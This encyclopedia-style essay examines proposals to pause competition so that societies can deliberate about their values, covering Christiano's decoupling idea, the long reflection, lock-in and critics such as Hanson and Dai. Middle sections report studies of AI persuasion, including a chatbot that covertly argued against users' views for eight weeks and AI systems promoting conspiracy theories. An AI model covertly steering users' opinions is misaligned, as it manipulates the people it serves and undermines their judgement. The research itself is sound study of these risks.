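# Pausing competition so that societies can deliberate about their values: why coordinated pauses are hard to carry out

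## What it means to pause competition, and where the idea comes from

A coordinated pause is an agreement among rivals to stop a competitive activity at the same time and on the same conditions. Countries have long made such agreements for limited ends, such as ceasefires and fishing moratoriums. Some philosophers and AI researchers have considered a much larger pause, in which people, companies and states would stop competing for a time so that everyone could think about what is worth wanting before the winners settle that question for the rest. They worry that competition shapes what people come to value as well as who gets what, and may do so faster than people can notice or object. The idea took shape between 2018 and 2021, in writing about the long-term future of humanity. Most of the practical discussion since then has concerned AI.

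### Competition, deliberation and a tall order

The terms "competition" and "deliberation", as used here, come from Paul Christiano's *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021). Christiano works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. By competition he means the struggle for money, territory, influence or military advantage. His examples are making money, racing to build infrastructure, running political campaigns, buying advertisements and fighting wars. By deliberation he means the process in which people think about what they want, learn about the world, talk to one another, resolve their disagreements, and look for better ways to do all of this.

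Some activities are part of both deliberation and competition, and persuasion is the most awkward example. People learn from argument, and a society that banned it could hardly deliberate. But argument also gives each speaker a chance to mislead the other, and a motive to become cleverer faster in order to mislead better. Christiano did not think this problem had a clean answer.

Christiano illustrated the problem with two parties, Alice and Bob, who can stand for two people, two firms or two countries. They could agree to stop fighting while they work out what they want and settle their differences. He called this "a tall order", because the agreement would have to halt both military conflict and any economic development that could later give one of them an advantage.

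That second condition means the agreement may have to cover almost all of ordinary economic life. Suppose Alice and Bob are countries that sign a ten-year truce, and Bob's economy then grows by 7 percent a year while Alice's stands still. By the end, Bob's economy has nearly doubled, and Alice, who spent the decade deliberating, has to bargain from a weaker position. If she foresees this, she will not stop building unless Bob does too. The truce therefore has to cover his factories, power stations and laboratories, and arguably his schools and birth rate, since all of these eventually add to his strength.

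Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, summarised the post for his Alignment Newsletter in 2021. He wrote that a pause "seems rather hard to implement" and went straight on to the alternative. Christiano had done much the same, though he was careful not to dismiss the pause as a goal. He thought it was so uncertain and far off that a stopgap was needed.

His stopgap was decoupling, which means letting competition continue while keeping it from affecting the outcome of deliberation, mainly by having AI systems do the competing. On this view, a pause is a special case of decoupling in which deliberation finishes before competition starts.

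### The long reflection

Christiano was writing in the context of a more ambitious proposal called the long reflection. In this period, humanity would work out its values after bringing the gravest dangers under control and before taking irreversible steps. The proposal's best-known advocates are the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord.

MacAskill described the long reflection in two 2018 podcast interviews, which *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) excerpts at length. He began with Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but defended slavery. MacAskill argued that people alive today are probably making equally serious moral mistakes without seeing them, so they should be slow to build a civilisation across the stars based on their present beliefs. He pictured some ten billion people, with far better technology and knowledge than ours, spending 10,000 years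 debating what is of value and not settling other star systems in the meantime.

In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a March 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord divided humanity's strategy into three phases: first reach existential security, where the risk of a catastrophe that ruins humanity's whole future is very low; then reflect; then act on the conclusions. He compared the first phase to putting out the fires in a house and fitting alarms and sprinklers. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), he wrote that if reason cannot settle some disputes, the aim would be the best available compromise among the remaining views.

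Their suggested lengths differ by a factor of thousands. MacAskill spoke of 10,000 years and of tens of thousands in one of the 2018 interviews, and of perhaps a million in the other. His 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*, suggests "many centuries". *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (Larks, 2022) quotes and criticises that passage. Ord guessed "centuries (or more)" in an endnote to *The Precipice*, which *Reading List Preview* (2022) reproduces. In the interview he preferred to say that it could last as long as it needed to.

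MacAskill got his figures by comparing the wait with the billions of years that might follow it, not by estimating how long moral inquiry takes. A young person might similarly weigh the time spent choosing a career against the length of a working life. Under his own post, Christiano roughly estimated that each year of delay in settling space would lose about a billionth of the future's value. At that rate, a delay of 10,000 years would lose one part in 100,000, and a million years one part in a thousand. By this estimate, humanity as a whole would lose very little by waiting, but that has no bearing on whether rivals now alive would stop competing for that long. Christiano himself had imagined a much shorter period of deliberation, ten years or more and perhaps up to a generation, and he conceded that even this might not be realistic.

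More recent versions are less strict about how long the reflection should last. The 2026 post *For A Deep Reflection* says Ord has explained that he never meant the long reflection as an exact proposal. It argues that with AI doing much of the thinking, a few years might achieve more than a thousand years of unaided human effort. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one possible form of "viatopia", a state of society that is on course for a very good future even though nobody yet knows what that future looks like.

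A coordinated pause differs from all of these in its starting point. MacAskill's first condition for the long reflection is that the risk of extinction has fallen to roughly zero. (The EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry records critics' doubts that the dangers can be removed before the reflection, since removing them may itself require irreversible decisions.) A pause would have to begin earlier, while the weapons are still in place, the markets are still open and the rivals still distrust each other. Its organizers would have only today's institutions to work with. The long reflection is therefore better understood as something a pause might help bring about than as a model for how to run one.

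Even so, the long reflection runs into the same difficulty as Alice and Bob. Larks quotes MacAskill's suggestion that the world would need to stop any one culture from growing strong enough to dominate the others, possibly with international rules to keep single countries from becoming too populous. Larks also thinks the idea can naturally be read as fairly harsh on economic growth, while granting that MacAskill does not clearly forbid it. When the interviewer from 80,000 Hours asked Ord what was most likely to keep humanity from reflecting well, suggesting market competition and irreconcilable values, Ord said that both worried him.

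### How much would stop

Proposals for a pause differ in how much activity they would halt. Alice and Bob's truce is among the broadest, because it covers everything that might shift the balance between them.

A pause on one technology is much narrower. *We're not ready*, an essay on the risks of advanced AI, describes the policy its writer would choose if the world shared the writer's fears: a global pause, backed by regulation, on investment in and work on more capable AI. Armies and most industries would carry on as before.

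A pause on a single dangerous activity is narrower still. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, proposes that the United States stop frontier AI development for one month and call an international convention once AI passes a certain threshold. Technical benchmarks would define the threshold, and a panel of experts would confirm that AI had passed it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Because the pause would stop only development, people could still use and sell existing systems. An even narrower pause could cover only, for example, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors that then do the same.

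The general idea of a pause is not specific to AI, but AI has become the main practical case, partly because of speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, the world should expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade. They think this would happen even without recursive self-improvement, and even if compute (the computing power used to train and run AI systems) stopped growing. At that pace, society would have about a tenth of the usual time to argue over each new invention. Christiano trusts moral change that comes from people talking, adjusting their norms a little, and raising another generation, a process that would not obviously speed up along with technology.

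AI could also make mistakes permanent through lock-in, where certain values, or certain holders of power, can no longer be changed. In the discussion under his post, Christiano said that one of his largest concerns about AI, once alignment is solved, is that it could let people lock in a poor view, for example by binding themselves to commitments that they cannot later escape. MacAskill writes in Forethought's essay that many of the world's biggest firms are racing to build AI far beyond human ability, but almost nobody has described what should come afterwards, so the default is whatever markets and geopolitics produce. MacAskill, a moral philosopher, told 80,000 Hours that he too had no clue what the good society would look like.

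AI is therefore a sensible place to begin, but a pause on AI would leave most competition in place. It would mainly slow one of Christiano's five examples, the race to build infrastructure, and only part of that race. Generals would still plan against each other. Companies would still compete in every other market, and they would compete in the AI market with the systems they had already released. Political campaigns and advertisers could keep using those systems to influence people's opinions, which is the pressure that affects deliberation most directly.

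A partial pause would also change the remaining contests. Christiano warned that many kinds of pause would greatly change the balance of power, for instance by making AI or military strength worth less. A country whose lead rests on its AI industry gives up more in an AI pause than one whose lead rests on its army, and both will know this when they negotiate.

### Pausing for safety and pausing to deliberate

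People want a pause on AI for different reasons, but most of the debate has been about technical safety. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, asks what holding back capabilities can contribute. He treats restraint as one of the things that developing advanced AI safely depends on, alongside progress in safety research and the ability to evaluate risks. *We're not ready* also focuses on protective measures, mainly better information security and breakthroughs in alignment science, and warns that even decades might not be enough to put them in place.

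A pause for deliberation has a different purpose from a safety pause, which could end once engineers showed that they can control the systems they build. In the second of the interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill imagined that they had succeeded completely, and that obedient "lapdog AIs" ran the economy and did exactly as people told them. People would still have to decide what to tell them. They could order the AIs to work out what is right and then do it, but MacAskill thought that would be reckless, because it would close off options that people ought to keep open. He wanted AI systems to supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while humans kept the judgement for themselves, at least for a very long time. The question about values would therefore become most pressing just when a safety pause could end, because people would then have the power to act on whatever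 answer they happened to hold.

Pausing for safety and pausing for deliberation overlap in practice. While a government uses a pause for safety research, citizens can use it to think and argue, though nothing obliges them to. But a government that has paused only for safety has no reason to set up assemblies, fund moral inquiry or restrain political advertising. Uncontrolled AI would end human deliberation, so anyone who cares about deliberation also has to care about safety.

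The different purposes of a pause call for different timing. Someone who fears an accident wants to stop well before the dangerous system exists. Someone who wants people to deliberate well has a reason to wait, because later AI systems could help them do it. MacAskill tries to serve both aims by setting the threshold for his convention early enough to come before catastrophic risk and late enough for advanced AI to assist the delegates. His is among the few concrete proposals for a pause devoted mainly to discussion, and it would last one month. In that time, delegates might agree on who may claim resources in space, but they would be unlikely to get far in deciding what those resources should be used for.

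## How competition can change what people value

Christiano doubted that people could fight over resources now and work out later what to use them for, because people and societies change while they compete. He sketched several ways this happens, most in a sentence or two, and other writers have explained the steps in more detail. History and experiments support some of these accounts, while others are arguments about a situation that has not yet arisen.

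### Values that help their holders win

Groups differ in what they value, and some values make a group better at winning. Suppose one country prizes military service and its neighbour prizes contemplation. The first will probably have the larger army. If it attacks, it may absorb the neighbour, or the neighbour may save itself by becoming more warlike. Either way, fewer people will value contemplation, even though nobody has shown that anything was wrong with it.

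Moorhouse and MacAskill give real cases of values changing after pressure or defeat in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a defining practice until the US federal government put intense pressure on the church. In 1890 its president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a divine revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons today disapprove of it. Many countries gave up slavery under pressure from Britain. Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing the Second World War.

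These cases are good evidence that power can change beliefs as well as behaviour. They do not show that it changes them for the worse, since hardly anyone now regrets the end of slavery. But a stronger party can have much the same effect when it is wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that modern values might be more authoritarian if Germany had won the war, and less individualistic if China had industrialised first. They worry that the long-run future could result from this kind of selection without anyone having chosen it, even if nearly everyone held the same moral view.

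Selection could also favour values that most people would welcome. People who care about future generations tend to save more and may have more children, so they could eventually own most of the world's wealth. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this possibility seriously but do not rely on it. A patient person can be devoted to a bad ideology, and the effect is slow, so others may make the big decisions before it has had time to work. Competition also removes some kinds of error, which is a reason to be cautious about suspending it.

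### Handing over decisions too early

A careful person would let an AI system make an important decision only once she trusted its judgement more than her own, but someone facing competition may not be able to wait that long. Suppose one firm lets an AI system choose suppliers and set prices within seconds, while a rival has a manager check each decision. If the AI system is even slightly better or cheaper, the rival must remove the manager or lose business. Christiano feared that people would therefore delegate to whichever kind of AI came first. Those systems' goals would then depend on which design was easiest to build and sell, which has no obvious connection with what anyone would want on reflection.

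*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this argument to whole societies. It argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the future without any AI system seizing power or anybody planning it. In its account, economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Firms need workers, whose wages let them buy what firms sell. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, who can withhold their work or refuse an order. If AI systems can do all these jobs better, firms and governments that rely on people will lose out to those that do not. Citizens might still vote, but a government that no longer needed their taxes or labour would have much less reason to listen to them.

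Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people who noticed what was happening could use one institution to correct another. Companies that have grown rich from automation can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Voters could ask the state to share out the proceeds, but they would then rely on a state that no longer needed them.

Culture could change in a similar way. In the past, a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear along with their communities. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read and watch, a harmful belief could keep spreading without a healthy human community to support it. People might still deliberate a great deal, but their conclusions would affect few important decisions.

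Nobody has yet measured the process this argument describes. Firms and states are clearly under pressure to adopt AI, but the claim that adoption would lead to a lasting loss of political influence rests mainly on an analogy with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. Even those governments need human soldiers and officials, so AI could take the process further than oil has, but the analogy cannot show that it would. Kulveit and colleagues propose checking the argument by tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A pause would be an attempt to interrupt that progress.

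### Ideas that spread for the wrong reasons

Ideas survive only if people pass them on, and an idea can spread because it is flattering, frightening, easy to remember or promoted by rich backers, as well as because it is true. MacAskill said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the quality of arguments influences people's moral beliefs, but that he thinks it is "a weak force". When parties compete for support, each has a motive to find whatever messages win people over. The public slowly learned to resist spam, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to speed up the search for effective messages, perhaps beyond the pace at which people can learn to resist them.

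Deliberation needs some form of persuasion. Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He says persuasion gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. We can't tell which of the two changed people's opinions from an experiment that measures only how far those opinions moved.

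*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In the first, British participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to research them and earned bonuses for doing well.

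The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the comparison group. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

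AI seems to have won by writing more. It sent nearly 300 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants who received a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel their partner had made things up. The comparison of checkable and accurate claims covers only 13 groups, so it is suggestive at best, but it fits Christiano's fear that a contest among persuaders may not reward the best-supported view.

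Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether the truth has an advantage in persuasion. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system, which argued either for the theory or against it. The systems could move belief in both directions, and the true side had no consistent advantage. But later corrections undid the false persuasion, and telling the system to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. Arguments against a conspiracy theory also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while arguments for one had little effect on them. This favours the truth, because ideas spread through what people write as well as what they privately believe.

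In all of these studies, researchers recruited people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks, then randomly assigned them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening. The other two groups kept the ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

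The eight weeks of covert argument changed support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error. The one open conversation changed it by 21 points. On the researchers' fuller measure of attitudes, covert argument had a small but statistically significant effect, about a tenth as large as that of open argument.

The main reason is that people seldom talked about anything relevant. The chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of users in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers had added features to the site to encourage talk about economics. More exposure did not obviously make the chatbot more persuasive, either. Users whose earlier chats suggested that they would give it many openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as users expected to give it few, but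 their views did not change any more. Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to go on using it.

A company determined to influence its users might do better, since Velez and colleagues kept the chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions, not its training. It might also do worse, because they picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to change. Their result is consistent with *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), in which Karthik Tadepalli looked for signs that AI was changing minds on a large scale outside experiments and found none.

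The contrast between 1 point and 21 probably overstates the lasting difference. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation right after it ended. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 of their participants five to ten months later and found that the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 21-point shift faded at the same rate, about 3 points would remain.

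These experiments measured opinions about policies and conspiracy theories, and small gifts to a charity, rather than values in Christiano's sense, but they bear on what might happen in a pause. The voters in the covert experiment were safe from persuasion largely because they rarely had long conversations about contested questions. A society that had stopped competing in order to think about its values would have many more such conversations, many of them with AI systems, and AI persuades best under these conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if everyone had equally good systems, influence could pass to the companies that build them, because those companies decide which positions their systems argue for.

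### Reaching agreement before anyone knows who will win

Competition can spoil deliberation even if nobody's values change. Christiano pointed out that if two people, Alice and Bob, try to settle their differences by talking at their own pace while the competition between them moves as fast as possible, one of them may become far more powerful before they finish talking.

Suppose two sides each have an even chance of winning everything if they fight, and extra resources matter less to each side the more it already has. For example, if the value of a share is its square root, everything is worth 1 and half of everything is worth about 0.71. Fighting is then worth 0.5 on average to each side, while an equal split is worth about 0.71, so both have good reason to agree to the split.

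Now suppose they keep talking and Alice pulls ahead. The table shows the smallest share each would accept instead of continuing to compete.

| Alice's chance of winning | Least Alice would accept | Least Bob would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 71% | 50% | 8% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.25% |
| 100% | 100% | nothing |

The equal split is no longer possible once Alice's chance of winning passes 71 percent, well before the contest is over. When she has certainly won, any agreement would leave her worse off, because Bob has nothing to offer in return. Agreement becomes harder because Alice has learned where she stands and cannot unlearn it, even though she is no greedier than before.

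The example depends on two assumptions. The first is that people value extra resources less the more they have. If Alice wants to own as many galaxies as possible and values each one equally, half of them are worth as much to her as an even chance of getting them all, and she will refuse an equal split if she has any lead. Moorhouse and MacAskill think some people might have preferences like this. The second is that the two sides agree about the odds. If each is 75 percent sure of winning, each will demand at least 56 percent of the resources, and no division can satisfy both.

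In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill applies the same reasoning to countries. He argues that advanced AI would create so much wealth that the United States should prefer a guaranteed 80 percent of it to an 80 percent chance of all of it.

Faster technological progress leaves less time to strike such a bargain. If AI capabilities double every year, a country six months ahead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If they double every month, a six-month lead makes its systems 64 times as capable. MacAskill expects progress could become so fast that even a small lead would soon be decisive.

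Alice and Bob could try to agree quickly, but Christiano thought that drawing up precise terms in a hurry would be far from the kind of deliberation they had wanted. He suggested they might first agree on something minimal, such as not looking at the result of the competition until they had worked out a better agreement. He called such ideas "pretty weird" and had no real solution, though the problem worried him less than persuasion did. The case for this danger is based on reasoning about bargains, not on observation, and on the assumption that the winner would keep a promise made before winning.

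### Lock-in and the value of waiting

An unfair result matters less if people can revise it later. In the past they usually could, because rulers died, the next generation wanted different things, and new inventions or foreign rivals upset the old order. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that advanced technology could end each of these sources of change. He uses a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the world becomes locked in when the range of ways it could realistically turn out in the long run shrinks sharply, though society may keep changing in other respects.

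MacAskill's main example is a constitution that AI enforces. A dominant power writes the constitution, trains an AI system to understand and uphold it, and gives that system authority over the police and the army, which by then consist largely of machines. It stores copies of the system in several places and occasionally reloads the original to check that later versions have not drifted. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain what they meant, instead of leaving the interpretation to the Supreme Court.

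A ruler could achieve all this in stages. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come long before the technology for permanent rule exists.

Rivalry usually works against lock-in, since it is one of the main reasons societies change. But a contest that someone can win outright may end with no rivals left to force change, and the winner's values could then last indefinitely. People with power have often tried to make their beliefs permanent, as Pope Innocent III did when he launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. The further claim that AI would let someone entrench a set of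 values permanently is a forecast.

The case for waiting is that some decisions cannot be reversed. If people wait ten years to divide up the resources of space, they will know more by then and can still choose almost any division open to them now. If they divide the resources today, they may be unable to change the division later. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value. MacAskill would like to postpone the settlement of space and slow the most rapid phase of AI progress, which he thinks would delay many irreversible decisions at once.

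If a decision cannot wait, he wants it to expire unless people renew it. He cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and started to negotiate permanent ones only after five years. The temporary terms helped bring in countries besides the United States.

As with Alice and Bob's truce, waiting works only if others wait too. A country that holds back from claiming resources in space gains nothing if a rival takes them in the meantime. Temporary arrangements also carry a risk. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, imagined a global convention that adopts a constitution for one year and then renegotiates it. A commenter, Jacob Watts, replied that a series of constitutions, each lasting longer than the one before, could just as well be how a world slides gradually into lock-in.

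### What a pause on AI alone would change

Pausing frontier AI development would help Alice and Bob's negotiations the most, provided that AI would determine which of them wins. Their odds of winning would stay the same throughout the talks as they were on the day the pause began. If Alice already had an 80 percent chance of winning, however, Bob would have to bargain on that basis. An early pause would therefore leave more room for fair terms than a late one.

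A pause would also postpone the strongest forms of lock-in, because a self-enforcing constitution would need AI systems more capable and dependable than any that exist today. Leaders could still entrench themselves by older methods. Delegation to AI would slow, because existing systems can do only so much, but firms would still be under pressure to hand over everything those systems can do.

The pause would do little about persuasion, since the systems that beat the champion debaters were already on the market. Protecting deliberation from them would require rules about how people use AI, even if nobody was building more of it. Values that help their holders win began spreading long before AI, and only Alice and Bob's full truce would stop that spread.

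## Whether people would deliberate well without competition

The case for a pause assumes that people would deliberate at least as well without competitive pressure. Christiano was not sure that they would. He saw competition as a sanity check on deliberation and found the idea of losing it scary, although on balance he still wanted to separate deliberation from competition. If the separation were complete, people's influence over the future would no longer depend on how well they thought about it.

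### Competition as a check on error

Christiano gave three examples of what could go wrong, reusing the names Alice and Bob. Alice does not care what happens to her share of the world's resources and never wants to think about it. Bob belongs to a community that reasons so badly that its members keep getting facts wrong and reach insane conclusions about what to do with their resources. Charlie is careless and will eventually go mad or build an AI system with the wrong goals. Normally all three would lose out to people who cared more or made fewer mistakes. If nobody could take their resources, everyone else could only hope that they came to their senses.

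Larks made a fuller case for this discipline in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*. Hunters with too many false beliefs went hungry, and firms that misjudge their customers lose money. Larks thinks people learn to reason carefully under such pressures and come to respect careful reasoning, which then benefits moral philosophy too. Without these pressures, ideas would still spread because they are fun to believe, make the believer look good or get doubters into trouble. Larks thinks this has already happened more in universities, where careers depend on colleagues' opinions, than in business, where hiring people for their beliefs costs money.

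This comparison is only an impression, and universities have also produced much of modern science without having to make a profit. A bigger difficulty is that competition mainly punishes mistakes that hurt the people who make them. A slave owner could go bankrupt by misjudging the price of cotton, but he could be wrong about slavery and stay rich until he died. Many of the worst moral errors go unpunished in this way because they harm other people.

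Larks also worried that if the economy stopped growing, one person could gain only at another's expense, so people would put less effort into producing things and more into politics. They would decide in advance that they deserve a larger share, then use moral arguments to claim it. This is a strong objection to Alice and Bob's full truce, but a weaker one to a pause on frontier AI, which would leave most sources of growth in place.

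Christiano still favoured decoupling because he thought competition was an unreliable safeguard and that careful people could do better. They could identify which of their choices would make them lose in open competition, then ask whether they still endorsed them. A country that spends heavily on its elderly might notice that a less generous rival would outgrow it, and decide to keep spending. But he feared that most people are not yet careful enough to be left to themselves. He hoped to keep some safe forms of competition, such as states competing to be good places to live, and suggested temporary restrictions that would end once people had shown enough competence. He described his views as unsettled.

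### The exchange between Dai and Christiano

In the comments under the post, Wei Dai, who has written for years about the philosophical problems that AI raises, asked Christiano whether deliberation had progressed as far as it had only because of competition. In his account, today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. Without such pressure, he thought, a society's standards can quickly decline, and nobody knows how to prevent that.

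Dai explained the process by comparing beliefs to clothes. People express beliefs partly to show what sort of person they are, so beliefs can change as fashions do, including beliefs about what makes a good argument. Some groups found, by chance, standards of argument that worked well, and competition helped those groups spread their influence. If competition stopped, standards would keep changing at random, but groups with better standards would no longer have an advantage.

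Christiano thought they disagreed mainly about how many people would go wrong. The optimistic view is that a few people would and competition weeds them out, while the pessimistic view is that nearly everybody would and only competition makes progress possible. He saw little evidence that societies decline permanently. He noted that violence or insecure property plays an essential part in many of the scenarios where standards slip badly, and that the decoupling he had in mind would remove both. He considered whether communist China might have recovered only because it was failing to solve practical problems, but saw little evidence for that either.

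Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, but he pointed to what he saw around him. In local policy discussions, people judged arguments by the speaker's race and sex. Several people close to him, including one he had trusted with much of his money, had become certain that the 2020 US presidential election was stolen. These are anecdotes from a highly competitive country, so if they are signs of decline, they suggest that competition does not reliably prevent it.

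Dai guessed that bad deliberation would destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that it would destroy about 10 percent through "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 percent through "hard" ones. He thought competition might halve the easy losses but would do little about most of the hard ones. On his figures, competition would save roughly 5 percent of the future's value by improving deliberation, so giving it up would be worthwhile if it would otherwise destroy more than that. Dai did not say how much of the loss competition would prevent, so his higher estimate does not necessarily support keeping it.

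Dai took up the subject again in *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), arguing that "AI pause" doesn't say what people are waiting for and that "long reflection" suggests they only lack time to think. He thinks people are too flawed to build extremely powerful technologies safely because they have no workable moral theory, are bad at philosophy without realising it, are easy to manipulate, and care a lot about status without admitting it. Correcting these flaws would take a long time and might fail. His main source of hope is that humanity has somehow made progress on these problems over its history, so he thinks it should preserve the conditions that made this possible and prevent anyone from gaining the power to end that progress.

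This hope is hard to reconcile with his 2021 argument. If competition between societies helped make progress possible, a pause that ended all competition would destroy part of what he wants to preserve.

Ord replied that he saw the long correction and the long reflection as parts of the same thing. He is more optimistic than Dai, because people have made great moral progress over three thousand years, often in very difficult circumstances. He thinks humanity should succeed if it avoids getting trapped and allows enough time, ideally thousands of years. Dai also doubts Ord's plan to make humanity secure before it reflects, because he thinks humanity cannot be secure until it has largely corrected itself. Until then, people could become overconfident and stop too early, or go wrong in a way they cannot undo.

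### Enforcement and conformity

The economist Robin Hanson made a different objection in *‘Long Reflection’ Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). He argued that irreversible change is ordinary, because many people's small choices in the same direction add up within a few decades to something extremely hard to undo. For example, nobody decided that cities should depend on cars, but few cities could now easily do without them. To prevent all such change for centuries, an authority would have to control ordinary life far more closely than it would to prevent nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson thinks it would be fair to call this authority a "world government".

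He also thought that people living through the pause would grow used to a static world devoted to discussion, and that many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, any small group could block the ending, and the pause might last forever. Felix Stocker, whose *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* Hanson quotes, thought the trouble would start earlier, since removing the gravest dangers might itself take a global government or a single dominant power.

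Larks's criticism of population limits shows how such a power could also weaken deliberation. MacAskill wanted people to be able to move between societies, since migration is some evidence of which societies are better to live in. But he also suggested limiting populations, and Larks pointed out that a popular country might then have to turn migrants away or even deport people, so migration would no longer show where people wanted to live.

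Ord considers part of Hanson's argument a straw man. In his reply to Dai, he said that neither he nor MacAskill had proposed banning all new technology and choices until the reflection ended. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or spreading through the galaxy. Hanson's own post quotes Ord's preference for the bare minimum of binding international rules. Such a limited pause answers the claim that the long reflection would have to freeze everyday life, but it would also let ordinary, unplanned change continue, and some of that change could be irreversible.

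In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one commenter accepted that a pause might never end but still preferred it to extinction, or to a future in which economic pressure had erased most human values. Hanson replied that he would rather have an unconstrained "Age of Em", the fiercely competitive society of copied human minds from his 2016 book, than an eternal long reflection. They disagree partly about what is worth keeping, so better forecasts would not fully settle the matter.

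The same commenter observed that most societies in history changed very slowly, so people seem well suited to living in a static one. That makes a long pause look more bearable, but it also supports Hanson's fear that people would not want to leave it.

Hanson allowed that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to consider especially important decisions. A pause on frontier AI lasting a few months or years could fit that description. His objection applies fully only to the much longer and broader pauses that would give people time to settle their values.

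### Who would deliberate, and through what institutions

Advocates of a long reflection have said little about how the ten billion people in MacAskill's description would organise it. Ord would rather have no formal structure, since philosophers managed without one for three thousand years and a badly designed one could trap people. Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, suggested learning from how institutions such as the US Constitution and the United Nations were founded, and called for case studies.

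In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026), antra, a contributor to the AI group Anima Labs, claims that committees have done good only when an issue was uncontroversial or out of the public eye. Ireland provides a counterexample. In 2016 its parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly chosen people and a judge as chair. Over five weekends they heard evidence about abortion, which the constitution then almost entirely banned, and discussed it in small groups. In the final ballots, 64 percent favoured allowing abortion for any reason. In a 2018 referendum, 66 percent of voters chose to remove the ban.

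The Irish case is closer than most to deliberation about values, because abortion raises moral questions that people feel strongly about. But Irish opinion had been changing for years, and there is no similar country without an assembly to compare Ireland with. We therefore can't tell how much the assembly changed people's minds and how much it reflected a change already under way.

Experiments with AI mediators allow closer comparisons. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts statements that the group might accept, and another predicts how strongly the members would endorse each one. The members then criticise the statement they receive, and the system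 revises it.

The study had 5,734 participants, who preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was fairly modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts it at a little over 56 percent, where 50 percent would be a tie. Groups were less divided afterwards. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the system at first weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but after the round of criticism it tended to give minority opinions too much weight.

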